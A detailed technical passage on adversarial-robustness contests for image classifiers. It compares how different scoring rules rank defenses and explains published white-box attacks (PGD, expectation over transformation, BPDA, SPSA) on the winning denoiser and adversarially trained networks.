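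Wilson's early stop has a similar effect because it also leaves the training image just past a decision boundary, though the boundary is that of an earlier network. Two of the three winners thus found it useful to adjust the perturbation to each image.

Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of PGD training. They argue that PGD training only approximates the worst image anyway, so the two methods should be compared in practice. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an L2 distance of 0.5, their network kept 67.6% accuracy and a public PGD-trained network kept 56.1%. The comparison favours their network, because the public one was trained against L∞ perturbations.

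For the challenge, the team took a ResNeXt-50 pretrained on the full ImageNet and trained it with DDN on Tiny ImageNet for nine epochs. The organizers' report gives the limit on perturbation size during training as ε = 2.0, but the training command that Rony and Hafemann published uses 1. A limit of 2.0 would have covered perturbations slightly larger than the best attack's median of 1.6.

### The organizers' retest

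After the challenge, Brendel and colleagues tested the three winning defenses again, alongside two of their baselines: the ResNet-50 with adversarial logit pairing and an ordinary ResNet-18. They used three sets of attacks:

| Attacks | Access to the defense | What the organizers found |
|---|---|---|
| The five baseline attacks from the first round | Labels only | Winners substantially better than baselines |
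| The five winning untargeted attacks | Labels only | Winners substantially better than baselines |
| Four gradient-based attacks | Full white-box access | Winners better "to a small extent" |

The third row is the challenge's closest equivalent to a test by informed attackers, and there the winners lost most of their advantage over the baselines. This may be partly because defenders had months to tune their entries against the leading label-only attacks. According to the code page, the defense track received 1,995 submissions, and defenders got a score for each one.

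White-box access also helps an attacker find smaller perturbations. The organizers note that the winning attacks, with only 1,000 queries, came much closer to the gradient-based attacks than the baseline attacks had. The challenge scores therefore reflected white-box robustness more accurately at the end than at the start, but they still overstated it.

The four gradient-based attacks were general methods, and an attack designed for one of these defenses might have found even smaller perturbations. But according to the teams' descriptions, none of the defenses contained a random step or an operation without a usable gradient, so an attacker could differentiate through the whole system.

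None of the winning defenses was robust by the organizers' own standard, which was that no attack should be able to find imperceptible perturbations for a robust network. In the organizers' examples of the smallest perturbations against these defenses, the changes to a lighthouse and a bus are clearly visible, though too weak to mislead a person, while the change to a parking meter is hard to see.

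### Why adversarial training replaced preprocessing

The top four defenses of 2017 had all processed the image before classifying it. The challenge's ban on random outputs ruled out iyswim's random resizing and padding, but not TSAIL's denoiser or Berdibekov's median filter, which always give the same result for the same image. TSAIL's defense would probably have been fast enough too, since it took about half a second per image in 2017 on pictures with 22 times as many pixel values as the challenge's.

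Query access weakened preprocessing defenses more generally. A filter can remove a transferred perturbation because the attacker computed it without the filter. But an attacker who can query the target sees labels produced by the filter and classifier together, and can keep only the perturbations that survive the filter. The score also measured the distance to the nearest mistake that an attack could find, so disrupting one perturbation gained a defense little if another of about the same size still worked.

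Still, Petuum-CMU's attack came third in the untargeted track even though it apparently queried the target model only to check finished images.

Defenders and attackers had also learned from earlier work. Rony and colleagues, citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, write that defenses based on random or non-differentiable steps had already been defeated. They considered PGD training the only defense that had proved somewhat robust. Among the attackers, ttbrunner had chosen its smooth noise with the 2017 defenses in mind.

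The images were only 64 × 64 pixels, which made it practical to act on this knowledge. A team with one graphics card could do its own adversarial training and come second, whereas most entrants in 2017 had to build on public networks. The organizers also gave every entrant an adversarially trained network to start from.

Adversarial training also won CAAD 2018, where Xie and colleagues trained on full-sized images using 128 graphics cards. That contest allowed no queries, and entrants could use random defenses, as the third-placed team did by adding noise to its input. Neither queries nor a ban on randomness was therefore necessary for adversarial training to win. In both 2018 contests, however, entrants knew about PGD training, and the most damaging attack on each image determined a defense's score.

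## How the scoring rule changes the ranking of defenses

The three contests each used a different rule to score defenses. Different rules can produce different rankings from the same set of right and wrong answers.

### Ten images and three attacks

Suppose three attacks each alter the same ten images. Defense A labels all ten correctly under the first two attacks but only one under the third. Defense B labels the same six correctly every time. Defense C labels eight correctly every time, but each attack fools it on a different pair of images.

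| Defense | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average score | Worst-case score | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Defense A beats defense B by ten points on the average score but loses to it by 50 points on the other two scores. Defense C wins on the first two scores but loses to B on the third, because six of C's ten images fail at least once.

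The average score corresponds to an attacker who picks an attack at random, and the worst-case score to one who finds the most damaging attack and uses it on every image. The all-or-nothing score corresponds to an attacker who tries every attack on each image and needs only one to work.

The all-or-nothing score can never exceed the worst-case score. Let $S_a$ be the set of images that a defense labels correctly under attack $a$, out of $N$ images. The all-or-nothing score counts the images that belong to all of these sets:

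$$\frac{1}{N}\left|\bigcap_{a \in A} S_a\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\min_{a \in A}|S_a| \;\le\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{|S_a|}{N}$$

The first inequality holds because an image that belongs to every set also belongs to the smallest one. The second holds because the smallest of several numbers can't exceed their average. The first two scores are equal when the worst attack fools the defense on every image where any other attack succeeds, as with A and B.

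Each mistake can remove at most one image from the all-or-nothing score, so the score is at least 100% minus the sum of the error rates under all the attacks. C has exactly this minimum score, 100% − 3 × 20% = 40%. With 145 attacks, as in 2017, the minimum drops to zero once the average error rate reaches 0.7%, so a defense with a high average score can still get an all-or-nothing score of zero.

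Of the three scores, the all-or-nothing score gives the tightest upper limit on how well a defense without random steps would resist the best possible attack. Defenses with random steps do especially badly under this score, which is fair if a real attacker can keep trying. A defense with an independent 99% chance of being right each time will be about 99% accurate under any one attack, but it will label only about 62% of the images correctly under every one of 48 attacks.

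### The 2017 defenses by their worst attack

After the 2017 contest, Kurakin and colleagues computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. The last two columns below follow from their scores, with 145 attacks on 5,000 images each:

| Rank by average | Defense | Average score | Worst-case score | Mistakes under all attacks | Share of mistakes from the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
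| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 33,956 | 13.0% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 55,445 | 6.7% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 61,741 | 5.9% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 63,828 | 5.5% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 64,820 | 7.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 92,989 | 2.5% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 164,642 | 3.0% |

The worst-case scores exactly reverse the order of the top four defenses. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because four entries have only 24 possible orders, the fifth-placed defense doesn't fit, and second and third place are only 73 images apart. The safer conclusion is that a high average score was of very little use for predicting the worst-case score.

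TSAIL's mistakes were unusually concentrated. One attack fooled its defense on 4,408 of the 5,000 images, but excluding that attack would have raised its average accuracy only from 95.3% to 95.9%. Given its total number of mistakes, at most 12 of the 145 attacks can have fooled it on more than half of the images.

Entrants also had little reason to fix such a weakness, because raising accuracy against one attack by 50 percentage points would have added only about 0.3 points to a defense's average.

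### The entry with the best worst case

Rafael Moraes's defense finished 24th but had the highest worst-case score of all 107 defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the defense randomly perturbed each image before passing it to their public Inception ResNet v2, which was also the best baseline. That network alone had a worst-case score of 1.9%. The random perturbation raised the worst-case score by about 52 points and the average score by about ten.

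The entry took a median of 17 seconds per batch, the same as the bare network, so it probably classified each image only once. The defense by iyswim put random resizing and padding in front of the same network. Its average score was five points higher than Moraes's, but its worst-case score was less than half as high.

The noise probably helped because many attackers had computed their perturbations on this same network. Such perturbations seem to be easy to disrupt, since Berdibekov's median filter had also worked best against perturbations computed on the defending network. The reason noise gave a better worst case than resizing is less clear. Sangxia Huang's second-placed attack, and perhaps others, optimized images to survive small geometric changes, which may have made resizing less effective. But Huang also perturbed the image randomly before computing gradients, so this can't be the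 whole explanation.

Tramèr and colleagues take the result as a sign that defenses using ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, and they contrast Moraes's entry with TSAIL's. The published scores only weakly support this, because TSAIL's defense also included two networks trained that way, and the baseline, which consisted only of such a network, had the lowest worst-case score in the table.

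Some attackers had full access to the network inside Moraes's defense, but none could see the defense itself or the kind of noise it added, so the 53.6% is not a white-box result either.

These figures also do not show that Moraes would have won under all-or-nothing scoring. The inequality limits the score to at most 53.6% for Moraes's defense and 11.8% for TSAIL's, but both could have scored close to zero. Over the 145 attacks, Moraes's defense made an average of 18.6 mistakes per image and TSAIL's made 6.8. If either defense had spread its mistakes evenly over the images, it would have failed at least once on every image.

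### The 2017 winner under the 2018 rule

Xie and colleagues tested TSAIL's defense against the five best attacks of 2017 under the CAAD 2018 rules. It scored 0.04%, which would be 20 of the 50,000 images in the full ImageNet validation set. When they removed the two most harmful attacks, the score rose to 13.4%.

The scoring rule explains only part of the fall from 95.3% to 0.04%. The perturbation budget also doubled, from at most 16 to 32. The test used only strong attacks, and its ordinary ImageNet pictures were harder to classify than the contest's.

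If the 2017 organizers had applied all-or-nothing scoring to their original results, with the original images and budgets, TSAIL would have scored at most 11.8%, its worst-case score. The new rule alone would therefore have removed at least 83 of the 95 points.

But the larger budget could also have caused most of the fall. Sharma and colleagues ran two strong attacks at ε = 32, which fooled the same defense on about 70% and 100% of the images, so its accuracy against either attack would have been low under any of the three scoring rules. Because the two causes overlap, it makes little sense to divide the 95-point fall between them.

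Xie and colleagues' network, which used plain adversarial training at ε = 16, still scored 43.1% in the same test despite the doubled perturbation limit.

The attacks by iwiwi and toshi-k, which had placed fourth and fifth in the untargeted track, did the most damage to the contest's best defense. The five attacks in the test were probably the top five of that track. If so, the three less damaging attacks had all ranked above these two.

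Both harmful attacks differed from the ones TSAIL had trained its denoisers on. iwiwi's network produced jigsaw patterns, and toshi-k smoothed the gradients, which leaves less of the fine detail that a denoiser can detect as noise.

### A distance instead of a percentage

The Adversarial Vision Challenge scored a defense by the median size, across images, of the smallest successful perturbation. If this median is $r$, then on about half of the images the defense withstood all five of the attacks that counted, up to an L2 distance of $r$. Its all-or-nothing score against those attacks is therefore about 50% when the budget is $r$.

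CAAD 2018 thus fixed the budget and measured the share of images that survived, while the Adversarial Vision Challenge fixed the share at one half and measured the budget. The two approaches can disagree about which defense is better. Take two defenses and five images, with invented distances:

| Defense | Smallest successful distances | Median | All-or-nothing at budget 1 | All-or-nothing at budget 3 |
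|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.6 | 100% | 0% |
| E | 0.2, 0.3, 1.7, 4.0, 5.0 | 1.7 | 60% | 40% |

E has the better median and wins at a budget of 3, but D wins at a budget of 1. E's median would stay the same even if an attacker could fool it on its two weakest images with almost no perturbation.

The top-five rule also selected attacks by how well they did across the five best models. An attack that worked extremely well on one of those models but poorly on the other four would probably have missed the top five, and so would not have affected that model's score. In CAAD 2018, where all 48 attacks counted, a single specialized attack could have lowered a defense's score to zero.

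### How scores depend on who enters

A defense's average score can change when someone enters a copy of an existing attack. In the first example, defense A beats B by 70% to 60%. If a second team submits a copy of attack 3, A's score falls to 22 out of 40, or 55%, and B wins with an unchanged 60%. Copies of attack 1 would instead increase A's lead. This was a practical problem in 2017, when many entrants ran similar attacks on the same public networks.

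Adding copies of an attack doesn't change the worst-case score, or the all-or-nothing score of a defense without random steps. But one new attack can lower both scores sharply, and no added attack can raise them. A score against five attacks therefore can't be directly compared with a score against 48, even with the same budget and images.

In 2017, the worst-case score also depended on whether programs finished in time. One attack gave TSAIL its lowest score, 11.8%. If that attack had timed out on even one of its 50 batches, TSAIL's worst-case score would have come from the next most damaging attack.

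Average scores are not directly comparable when they come from different sets of attacks. TSAIL won the 2017 final with 95.3%, but the public network of Tramèr and colleagues had already reached that score against weaker attacks in the first development round.

Brendel and colleagues say that the circularity of their scoring rule did not affect the final, where they ran every model against every attack. That may be enough to find the top five entries, but the scores still depended on which attacks people had submitted.

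### Giving strong opponents more weight

A scoring rule can reduce the influence of weak entries by giving strong opponents more weight. The PageRank-like analysis on Kaggle that moved iwiwi's attack from fourth place to first presumably did this, but neither Kurakin and colleagues nor Akiba gives its formula.

PageRank treats a web page as important if other important pages link to it. Similarly, a contest can treat an attack as strong if it fools strong defenses, and a defense as strong if it resists strong attacks. This definition is circular, but a computer can start with equal weights for all attacks and defenses and recalculate them until they stop changing.

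Here is one round of such a calculation, with invented success rates for two attacks. Each defense's weight is its average accuracy against both attacks, which is 20% for each weak defense and 65% for the strong one:

| Attack | Weak defense 1 | Weak defense 2 | Strong defense | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 44% |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

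Attack P wins on the plain average because it always fools the two weak defenses, but attack Q wins once the defenses are weighted. Further rounds, which also weight the attacks, bring P's score to about 48% and leave Q's at 60%.

The retest of TSAIL's defense supports iwiwi's claim that its attack was especially effective against strong defenses, as does the success of the same kind of attack in CAAD 2018. But at least one defense resisted iwiwi's attack on 86.5% of the images, and the attack's lowest success rate against any defense was lower than that of any other top-five untargeted attack. The winner of the untargeted track therefore depends on the scoring rule. TSAIL wins by average score, Huang by having the highest minimum success rate across defenses, and iwiwi by the PageRank-like method.

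Even with weighting, the ranking still depends on who enters, because the weights come from the results. If most of the strong defenses share a weakness, an attack that exploits it will rank high even if it fails against other kinds of defense.

Sometimes the results contain no consistent order for a better formula to find. Suppose three defenses face three attacks on ten images:

| Defense | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
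|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Y | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Defense X beats defense Y under two of the three attacks, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two. All three average 70% and have a worst-case score of 50%. If nobody had entered attack 1, Z would have the best average. Without attack 2, X would, and without attack 3, Y would.

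## White-box attacks on the winning preprocessing defenses

Attackers in the 2017 contest could not see TSAIL's denoiser. In April 2018, six months after the final, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reported a white-box attack on it. Athalye and Carlini used the code and trained weights that TSAIL had released and ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, with ε = 4. This reduced accuracy on ImageNet pictures to 0%. When they chose a target label at random for each picture, the attack made the classifier output that label every time.

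TSAIL's own "white-box" test of the logit guided denoiser used a perturbation budget of ε = 4, the smallest in the contest and a quarter of the largest. The denoiser kept accuracy at 75.2%, one point lower than on unaltered pictures.

### Why ordinary PGD was enough

The difference lies in which gradient the attacker computes. Let $f$ be the classifier and $D$ the denoiser. TSAIL's tests used the gradient of $J(f(x), y)$, as if the denoiser did not exist. The defense actually computes $f(D(x))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

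$$\nabla_x J\left(f(D(x)), y\right) = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\right)^{T} \nabla_z J\left(f(z), y\right)\Big|_{z = D(x)}$$

The matrix $\partial D/\partial x$ gives how each denoised pixel value responds to each input value. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no random steps, so standard software computes this product automatically. TSAIL had used much the same calculation to train the denoiser, backpropagating the loss through the classifier to the denoiser's weights.

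A toy example with two pixel values shows what the attacker gains. Suppose the "denoiser" replaces the change at each pixel with the average of the two changes. The right label starts with a lead of 5 over the next label, and the slopes of this lead with respect to the two denoised values are +3 and −1. The attacker wants to lower the lead with ε = 4:

| | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the denoiser |
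|---|---|---|
| Slopes the attacker computes | +3, −1 | +1, +1 |
| Changes to the two pixels | −4, +4 | −4, −4 |
| Changes left after denoising | 0, 0 | −4, −4 |
| Lead of the right label without the denoiser | −11 | −3 |
| Lead of the right label with the denoiser | 5 | −3 |

The first attack does more damage to the classifier alone, but the denoiser removes its effect completely. The second attack uses a change to the image that the denoiser doesn't remove.

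Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind made this comparison on the real denoiser in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and ε = 2. The defense kept 75% accuracy when they computed the perturbations on the undefended classifier, as TSAIL had, but accuracy fell to 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

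The paper is best known for attacks that need no gradients, but the team did not need one to break the denoiser.

Uesato and colleagues define a defense's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the error measured with that attack and the defense's true worst-case error. For the denoiser this gap was 75 percentage points, so the kind of test TSAIL used gave almost no information about the denoiser's white-box robustness.

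TSAIL's contest entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Athalye and Carlini do not state whether they attacked all four or a single pair, so their 0% may not apply to the exact entry. The full entry would probably not have been much more robust, because an average of logits is also differentiable and PGD would work in the same way with about four times the computation. NorthwestSec's white-box success rate of about 98% against the same denoiser supports this.

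### Averaging gradients over random transformations

The second-placed defense, iyswim's random resizing and padding, makes a useful gradient harder to compute. An attacker can compute the gradient for one random pattern, but the defense will probably use a different pattern when it classifies the image.

The solution is to attack the average over all patterns. Let $t$ be a random pattern from the distribution $T$ that the defense uses. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and a sample of $k$ patterns can estimate it:

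$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[J\left(f(t(x)), y\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x J\left(f(t(x)), y\right)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J\left(f(t_i(x)), y\right)$$

The attacker draws new patterns at every step. This technique, which Sangxia Huang's 2017 attack had also used, is called expectation over transformation.

The iyswim team, Xie and colleagues, had dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns as computationally impossible. But the attacker only needs a good estimate of the average gradient, and its precision depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of patterns. If the gradient at a pixel has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across patterns, the average of $k$ independent samples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. An attack of 1,000 steps needs 10,000 gradients with ten patterns per step, compared with about 12.5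 million if it uses every pattern at every step.

Drawing new patterns also avoids a weakness in the team's own strongest test, which attacked the same 21 patterns throughout. In that test, the Carlini-Wagner attack left Inception v3 with 0.6% accuracy on those patterns but 62.9% on randomly drawn ones, so the perturbation had at least partly overfitted to the 21 patterns.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner optimized over the whole distribution instead. They used 1,000 random ImageNet images, a random target label for each, and ε = 0.031 on the 0–1 scale (about 8 out of 255). Every targeted attack succeeded, and accuracy fell to 0.0%, compared with 32.8% in the defenders' own strongest test on the same type of network.

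An attack counted as successful only if it worked in all ten attempts. If the classifier had kept just a 1% chance of labeling each picture correctly per attempt, it would have labeled about 96 of the 1,000 pictures correctly at least once, and the attacks on those pictures would have counted as failures.

Uesato and colleagues got a similar result with ε = 2 and a single random pattern per step. Accuracy was 36% when they repeated the defenders' 21-pattern attack and about 1% under their own. One pattern gives a very noisy gradient, but the noise partly cancels out over many steps.

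### Which classifier the researchers attacked

Neither group attacked the exact contest entry, which used the Inception ResNet v2 from ensemble adversarial training and averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner put the random layers in front of an ordinary Inception v3. Uesato and colleagues deliberately studied each defensive idea separately, without adding adversarial training.

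The averaging should not have helped against this attack, and may have weakened the defense. Averaging brings the defense's output closer to the average that the attacker is optimizing, so the attacker has less randomness to deal with.

The stronger network could have mattered more, since it did much better than Inception v3 in the defenders' own 21-pattern test. But ensemble adversarial training gives little protection against iterated white-box attacks, and even the iyswim members' later transfer attack fooled a rebuilt version of the whole entry on 69.8% of pictures. An attack tailored to the entry would very probably have broken it at the contest's larger budgets, though the published 0.0% accuracy at ε = 8 is for Inception v3.

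### Filters without a useful gradient

Some preprocessing steps have no useful gradient. With the two-bit defense from CAAD 2018, for example, raising a value from 120 to 127 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, and at 128 the output jumps.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the filter $g$ normally to get the classifier's output. When computing the gradient, they pretend that the filter leaves the picture unchanged:

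$$\nabla_x J\left(f(g(x)), y\right) \approx \nabla_z J\left(f(z), y\right)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

If the classifier's loss rises as the coarse pixel gets brighter, the attack keeps raising the original value, even though the first few steps have no effect. With ε = 8, it can raise the value from 120 to 128, which crosses the boundary. The approximation works because the filtered picture still resembles the original.

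*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applies these methods to five image transformations that another research team had proposed as defenses. BPDA bypassed JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and averaging over random transformations bypassed cropping and rescaling. The researchers combined both methods against the remaining two transformations, which were random and had no useful gradient. The attacks reduced the strongest of the five defenses to 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget its inventors had considered.

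JPEG compression is also where Uesato and colleagues used their gradient-free attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It changes every pixel value at once by a small amount δ, up or down at random, and compares the loss with that of the opposite change. With a random vector $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1, one estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

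SPSA averages many gradient estimates because a single one is very poor. At ε = 2, a classifier defended with JPEG compression had 15% accuracy on PGD images generated against the undefended classifier, and 0% under SPSA.

This attack needs only the model's class scores. The team used 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps. At two evaluations per estimate, attacking one picture could take about 1.6 million evaluations. The Adversarial Vision Challenge had a limit of 1,000 queries, each returning only a label.

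Neither group directly attacked the third- and fourth-placed defenses of 2017. But known attacks cover JPEG compression, geometric changes and filters, so there is little reason to expect either defense would have withstood an attacker who knew about it.

### Does an attacker know that there is a defense?

Before anyone published such results, Liao and colleagues on the TSAIL team had argued that black-box attacks matter more than white-box ones. Their denoiser had done very well in the contest, which tested defenses against black-box attacks.

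Uesato and colleagues consider much of the reported progress on white-box robustness illusory, but they count the guided denoiser as real progress against black-box attackers.

Athalye and Carlini reply that robustness to an "oblivious" attacker, one unaware of the defense, is "not useful". Carlini and Wagner had introduced this extremely weak attacker to show that some defenses failed even against it, and many older defenses had already withstood it. Any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defense. Even a black-box attacker may know what kind of defense it is, since only its exact parameters are secret. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

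TSAIL is right that 0% under a white-box attack does not contradict a contest score of 95.3%, because the two figures were measured against different attackers. But its paper also wrongly claimed white-box robustness.

The critics are right that the contest left out a realistic attacker, one who knew that TSAIL was using a denoiser but didn't have its weights. Entrants in 2017 had neither the weights nor this knowledge. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could have trained a similar one, attacked through it and hoped that the images would transfer to TSAIL's defense. TSAIL's description of its method made this possible for everyone after the contest.

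The contest also falls short of the standard in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which holds that a convincing test should at least reveal the architecture and training method and allow queries. The paper also objects to artificial limits on computation, such as a cap below several thousand attack iterations, and TSAIL's winning untargeted attack had time for only ten iterations.

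Their claim that white-box failures tend to carry over to black-box attacks is harder to assess. The iyswim members' transfer attack fooled TSAIL's defense on less than a quarter of pictures at the contest budgets. At ε = 32, however, the attack network that won the untargeted track of CAAD 2018 fooled it on all of them.

The most damaging evidence against TSAIL's defense is its worst-case score of 11.8% in the 2017 contest, because the attacker who caused it presumably didn't know about the denoiser either. The defense was therefore robust to the average unaware attacker but not to the most successful one.

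### The order of defenses in a 2019 benchmark

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 models under white-box, transfer and query attacks. It did not include TSAIL's denoiser, which three of the paper's seven authors had helped to develop. The paper lists denoising with autoencoders among the input transformations that adaptive attacks can evade.

For random defenses, their white-box attacks used averaged gradients, and for filters without a useful gradient they used an approximation. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 for untargeted attacks with ε = 8. NES and NAttack are query attacks that see the model's class scores and may make up to 20,000 queries:

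| Model | No attack | Transfer, iterated FGSM | Queries, NES | Queries, NAttack | White-box, iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-56 with JPEG compression | 80.9% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Random self-ensemble (noise inside the network) | 86.1% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% | 23.5% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
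| TRADES | 84.9% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 56.8% |

Under transfer attack, the undefended network did as well as the PGD-trained one and only two points worse than TRADES, the method that won the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Under white-box attack, the undefended network got everything wrong. The transfer results partly depend on the substitute model used to generate the attacks. Dong and colleagues used the PGD-trained network to attack TRADES, and TRADES to attack every other model. An undefended substitute would probably have fooled the undefended network more often.

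The random self-ensemble ranked first under NES and third under white-box attack. NES estimates a gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images, but with a random defense the scores may differ only because the noise has changed. NAttack instead learns a distribution of perturbations likely to succeed, and it lowered accuracy by a further 31 points.

On ImageNet, the benchmark includes two methods that did well in the contests. One is iyswim's random resizing and padding, again in front of an ordinary Inception v3. The other is the ResNet-152 version of the feature denoising network with which Xie and colleagues won CAAD 2018. Dong and colleagues present these results as curves and find opposite orders:

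| Attack on ImageNet models | What the benchmark found |
|---|---|
| Transfer from a ResNet-152 | No overall winner named; momentum and random resizing made attacks stronger |
| Queries, scores or labels only | Random resizing and padding, and another randomized defense, had the highest accuracy in most cases |
| White-box | Feature denoising with adversarial training did best |

Random resizing keeps accuracy high under query attacks, which is an obstacle for an attacker with few queries. But an attacker could send each image several times and average the scores, which multiplies the number of queries but requires no knowledge of the weights.

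Which defense ranks higher can also depend on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, TRADES was more accurate than PGD training under white-box attacks at a budget of about 13 out of 255, but less accurate at about 38.

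## White-box attacks on the winning adversarially trained models

TSAIL's denoiser failed completely when attackers ran PGD through it, even at ε = 4. The network that won CAAD 2018 also contains denoising steps, and an attacker with its weights can compute gradients through them just as easily. When Xie and colleagues ran such attacks on their own networks at ε = 16, the networks kept much of their accuracy.

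### The winners' own tests

The team attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each attack started at a random point within the budget and pushed the image towards a wrong class drawn at random. The step size was 1, except in the ten-step attack, where steps of 1 could have moved a pixel value by only 10 and the team used 1.6 instead. The table gives the share of images that still received the right label:

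| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 without denoising blocks | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| CAAD 2018 entry (ResNeXt-101, a block after every residual block) | 56.0% | 40.4% | – |

The four blocks added 3.2 points under ten steps and 3.4 points under 2,000, almost exactly as much as against the 2017 transfer attacks. Most of the robustness again came from adversarial training. Simple mean and median filters inside the network also beat empty blocks against white-box attacks, which they had not convincingly done against transfer attacks.

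Increasing the attack from 10 to 2,000 steps took 200 times as much computation and lowered the denoising network's accuracy by 13 percentage points. Accuracy had nearly stopped falling by 1,000 steps, so a longer run of the same attack would probably not have lowered it much further.

The contest entry was slightly ahead of the ResNet-152 after ten attack steps but five points behind it after 100, so a test of only ten steps would have ranked them in the wrong order. The team had trained the two models with slightly different settings.

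Adversarial training cost the ResNet-152 with denoising blocks nearly 14 points on unaltered pictures, where the same network reached 79.1% after normal training.

### Why a random target is easier to resist

These attacks aimed at one class drawn from 999 wrong ones, which makes the test milder than it looks. Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit of class $i$, and let $m_i(x) = f_y(x) - f_i(x)$ be the lead of the right label $y$ over that class. The network makes a mistake as soon as any of the 999 leads turns negative. If the lead is roughly linear near the image, an attack with an L∞ budget can reach class $i$ only if

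$$m_i(x) \le \varepsilon\,\left\|\nabla_x m_i(x)\right\|_1$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if this holds for any wrong class, while an attack with a random target succeeds only if it holds for that target.

Suppose a network is shown a beagle and scores "beagle" 3 points above "basset hound" and 12 above "school bus", and the allowed perturbation can reduce any one lead by 5. An untargeted attack can make the network answer "basset hound", but an attack targeting "school bus" leaves "beagle" 7 points ahead of it. If only ten of the 999 wrong classes are within reach, a randomly chosen target will be one of them about 1% of the time. The attack targeting "school bus" may still cause a different mistake, because it also weakens the evidence for "beagle". Xie and colleagues counted such mistakes against their network.

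They had a precedent for using random targets, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had recommended targeted attacks for ImageNet. But Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, point out that this advice is for people presenting an attack, because an attack that can produce any chosen label is stronger than one that can't. A defense that resists only random targets is weaker than one that also resists untargeted attacks.

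Xie and colleagues had also trained their networks on random targets, so their test closely matched the training.

### Untargeted attacks on the published networks

Xie and colleagues released their trained networks, and a team mostly from DeepMind attacked two of them without a target. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used a loss that compares the right label with whichever wrong label is currently highest:

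$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \left[\max_{i \ne y} f_i(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\right]$$

The leading wrong label can change during the attack, so the attack is free to switch from one dog breed to another. It ran for 200 steps of decreasing size from each of 20 random starting points, and one success in 20 was enough. The team used the first 1,000 images of the test set. It also trained new networks at ε = 4, including some with its own method, local linearity regularization (LLR):

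| Network (all ResNet-152) | ε | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, no denoising | 16 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Xie and colleagues, with denoising | 16 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| LLR | 16 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Retrained, no denoising | 4 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Retrained, with denoising | 4 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
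| LLR | 4 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The denoising network kept 42.6% accuracy under 2,000 steps towards random targets, but 7.5% under the untargeted attack with the same budget. These results are compatible because the untargeted attack counts any mistake as a success. The network misclassified 92.5% of the images under that attack, including those it misclassified without an attack. The last column shows that the targeted attack produced the chosen random label on 38% of the images.

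The difference is even clearer at ε = 4. The attack with random targets succeeded on only four or five images in 1,000, yet the untargeted attack lowered accuracy by about 30 points. The targeted result alone could have made these networks seem nearly unbreakable.

The denoising blocks made little difference in these tests. Results with the blocks were better by 12 images in 1,000 at ε = 16 and worse by eight at ε = 4, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

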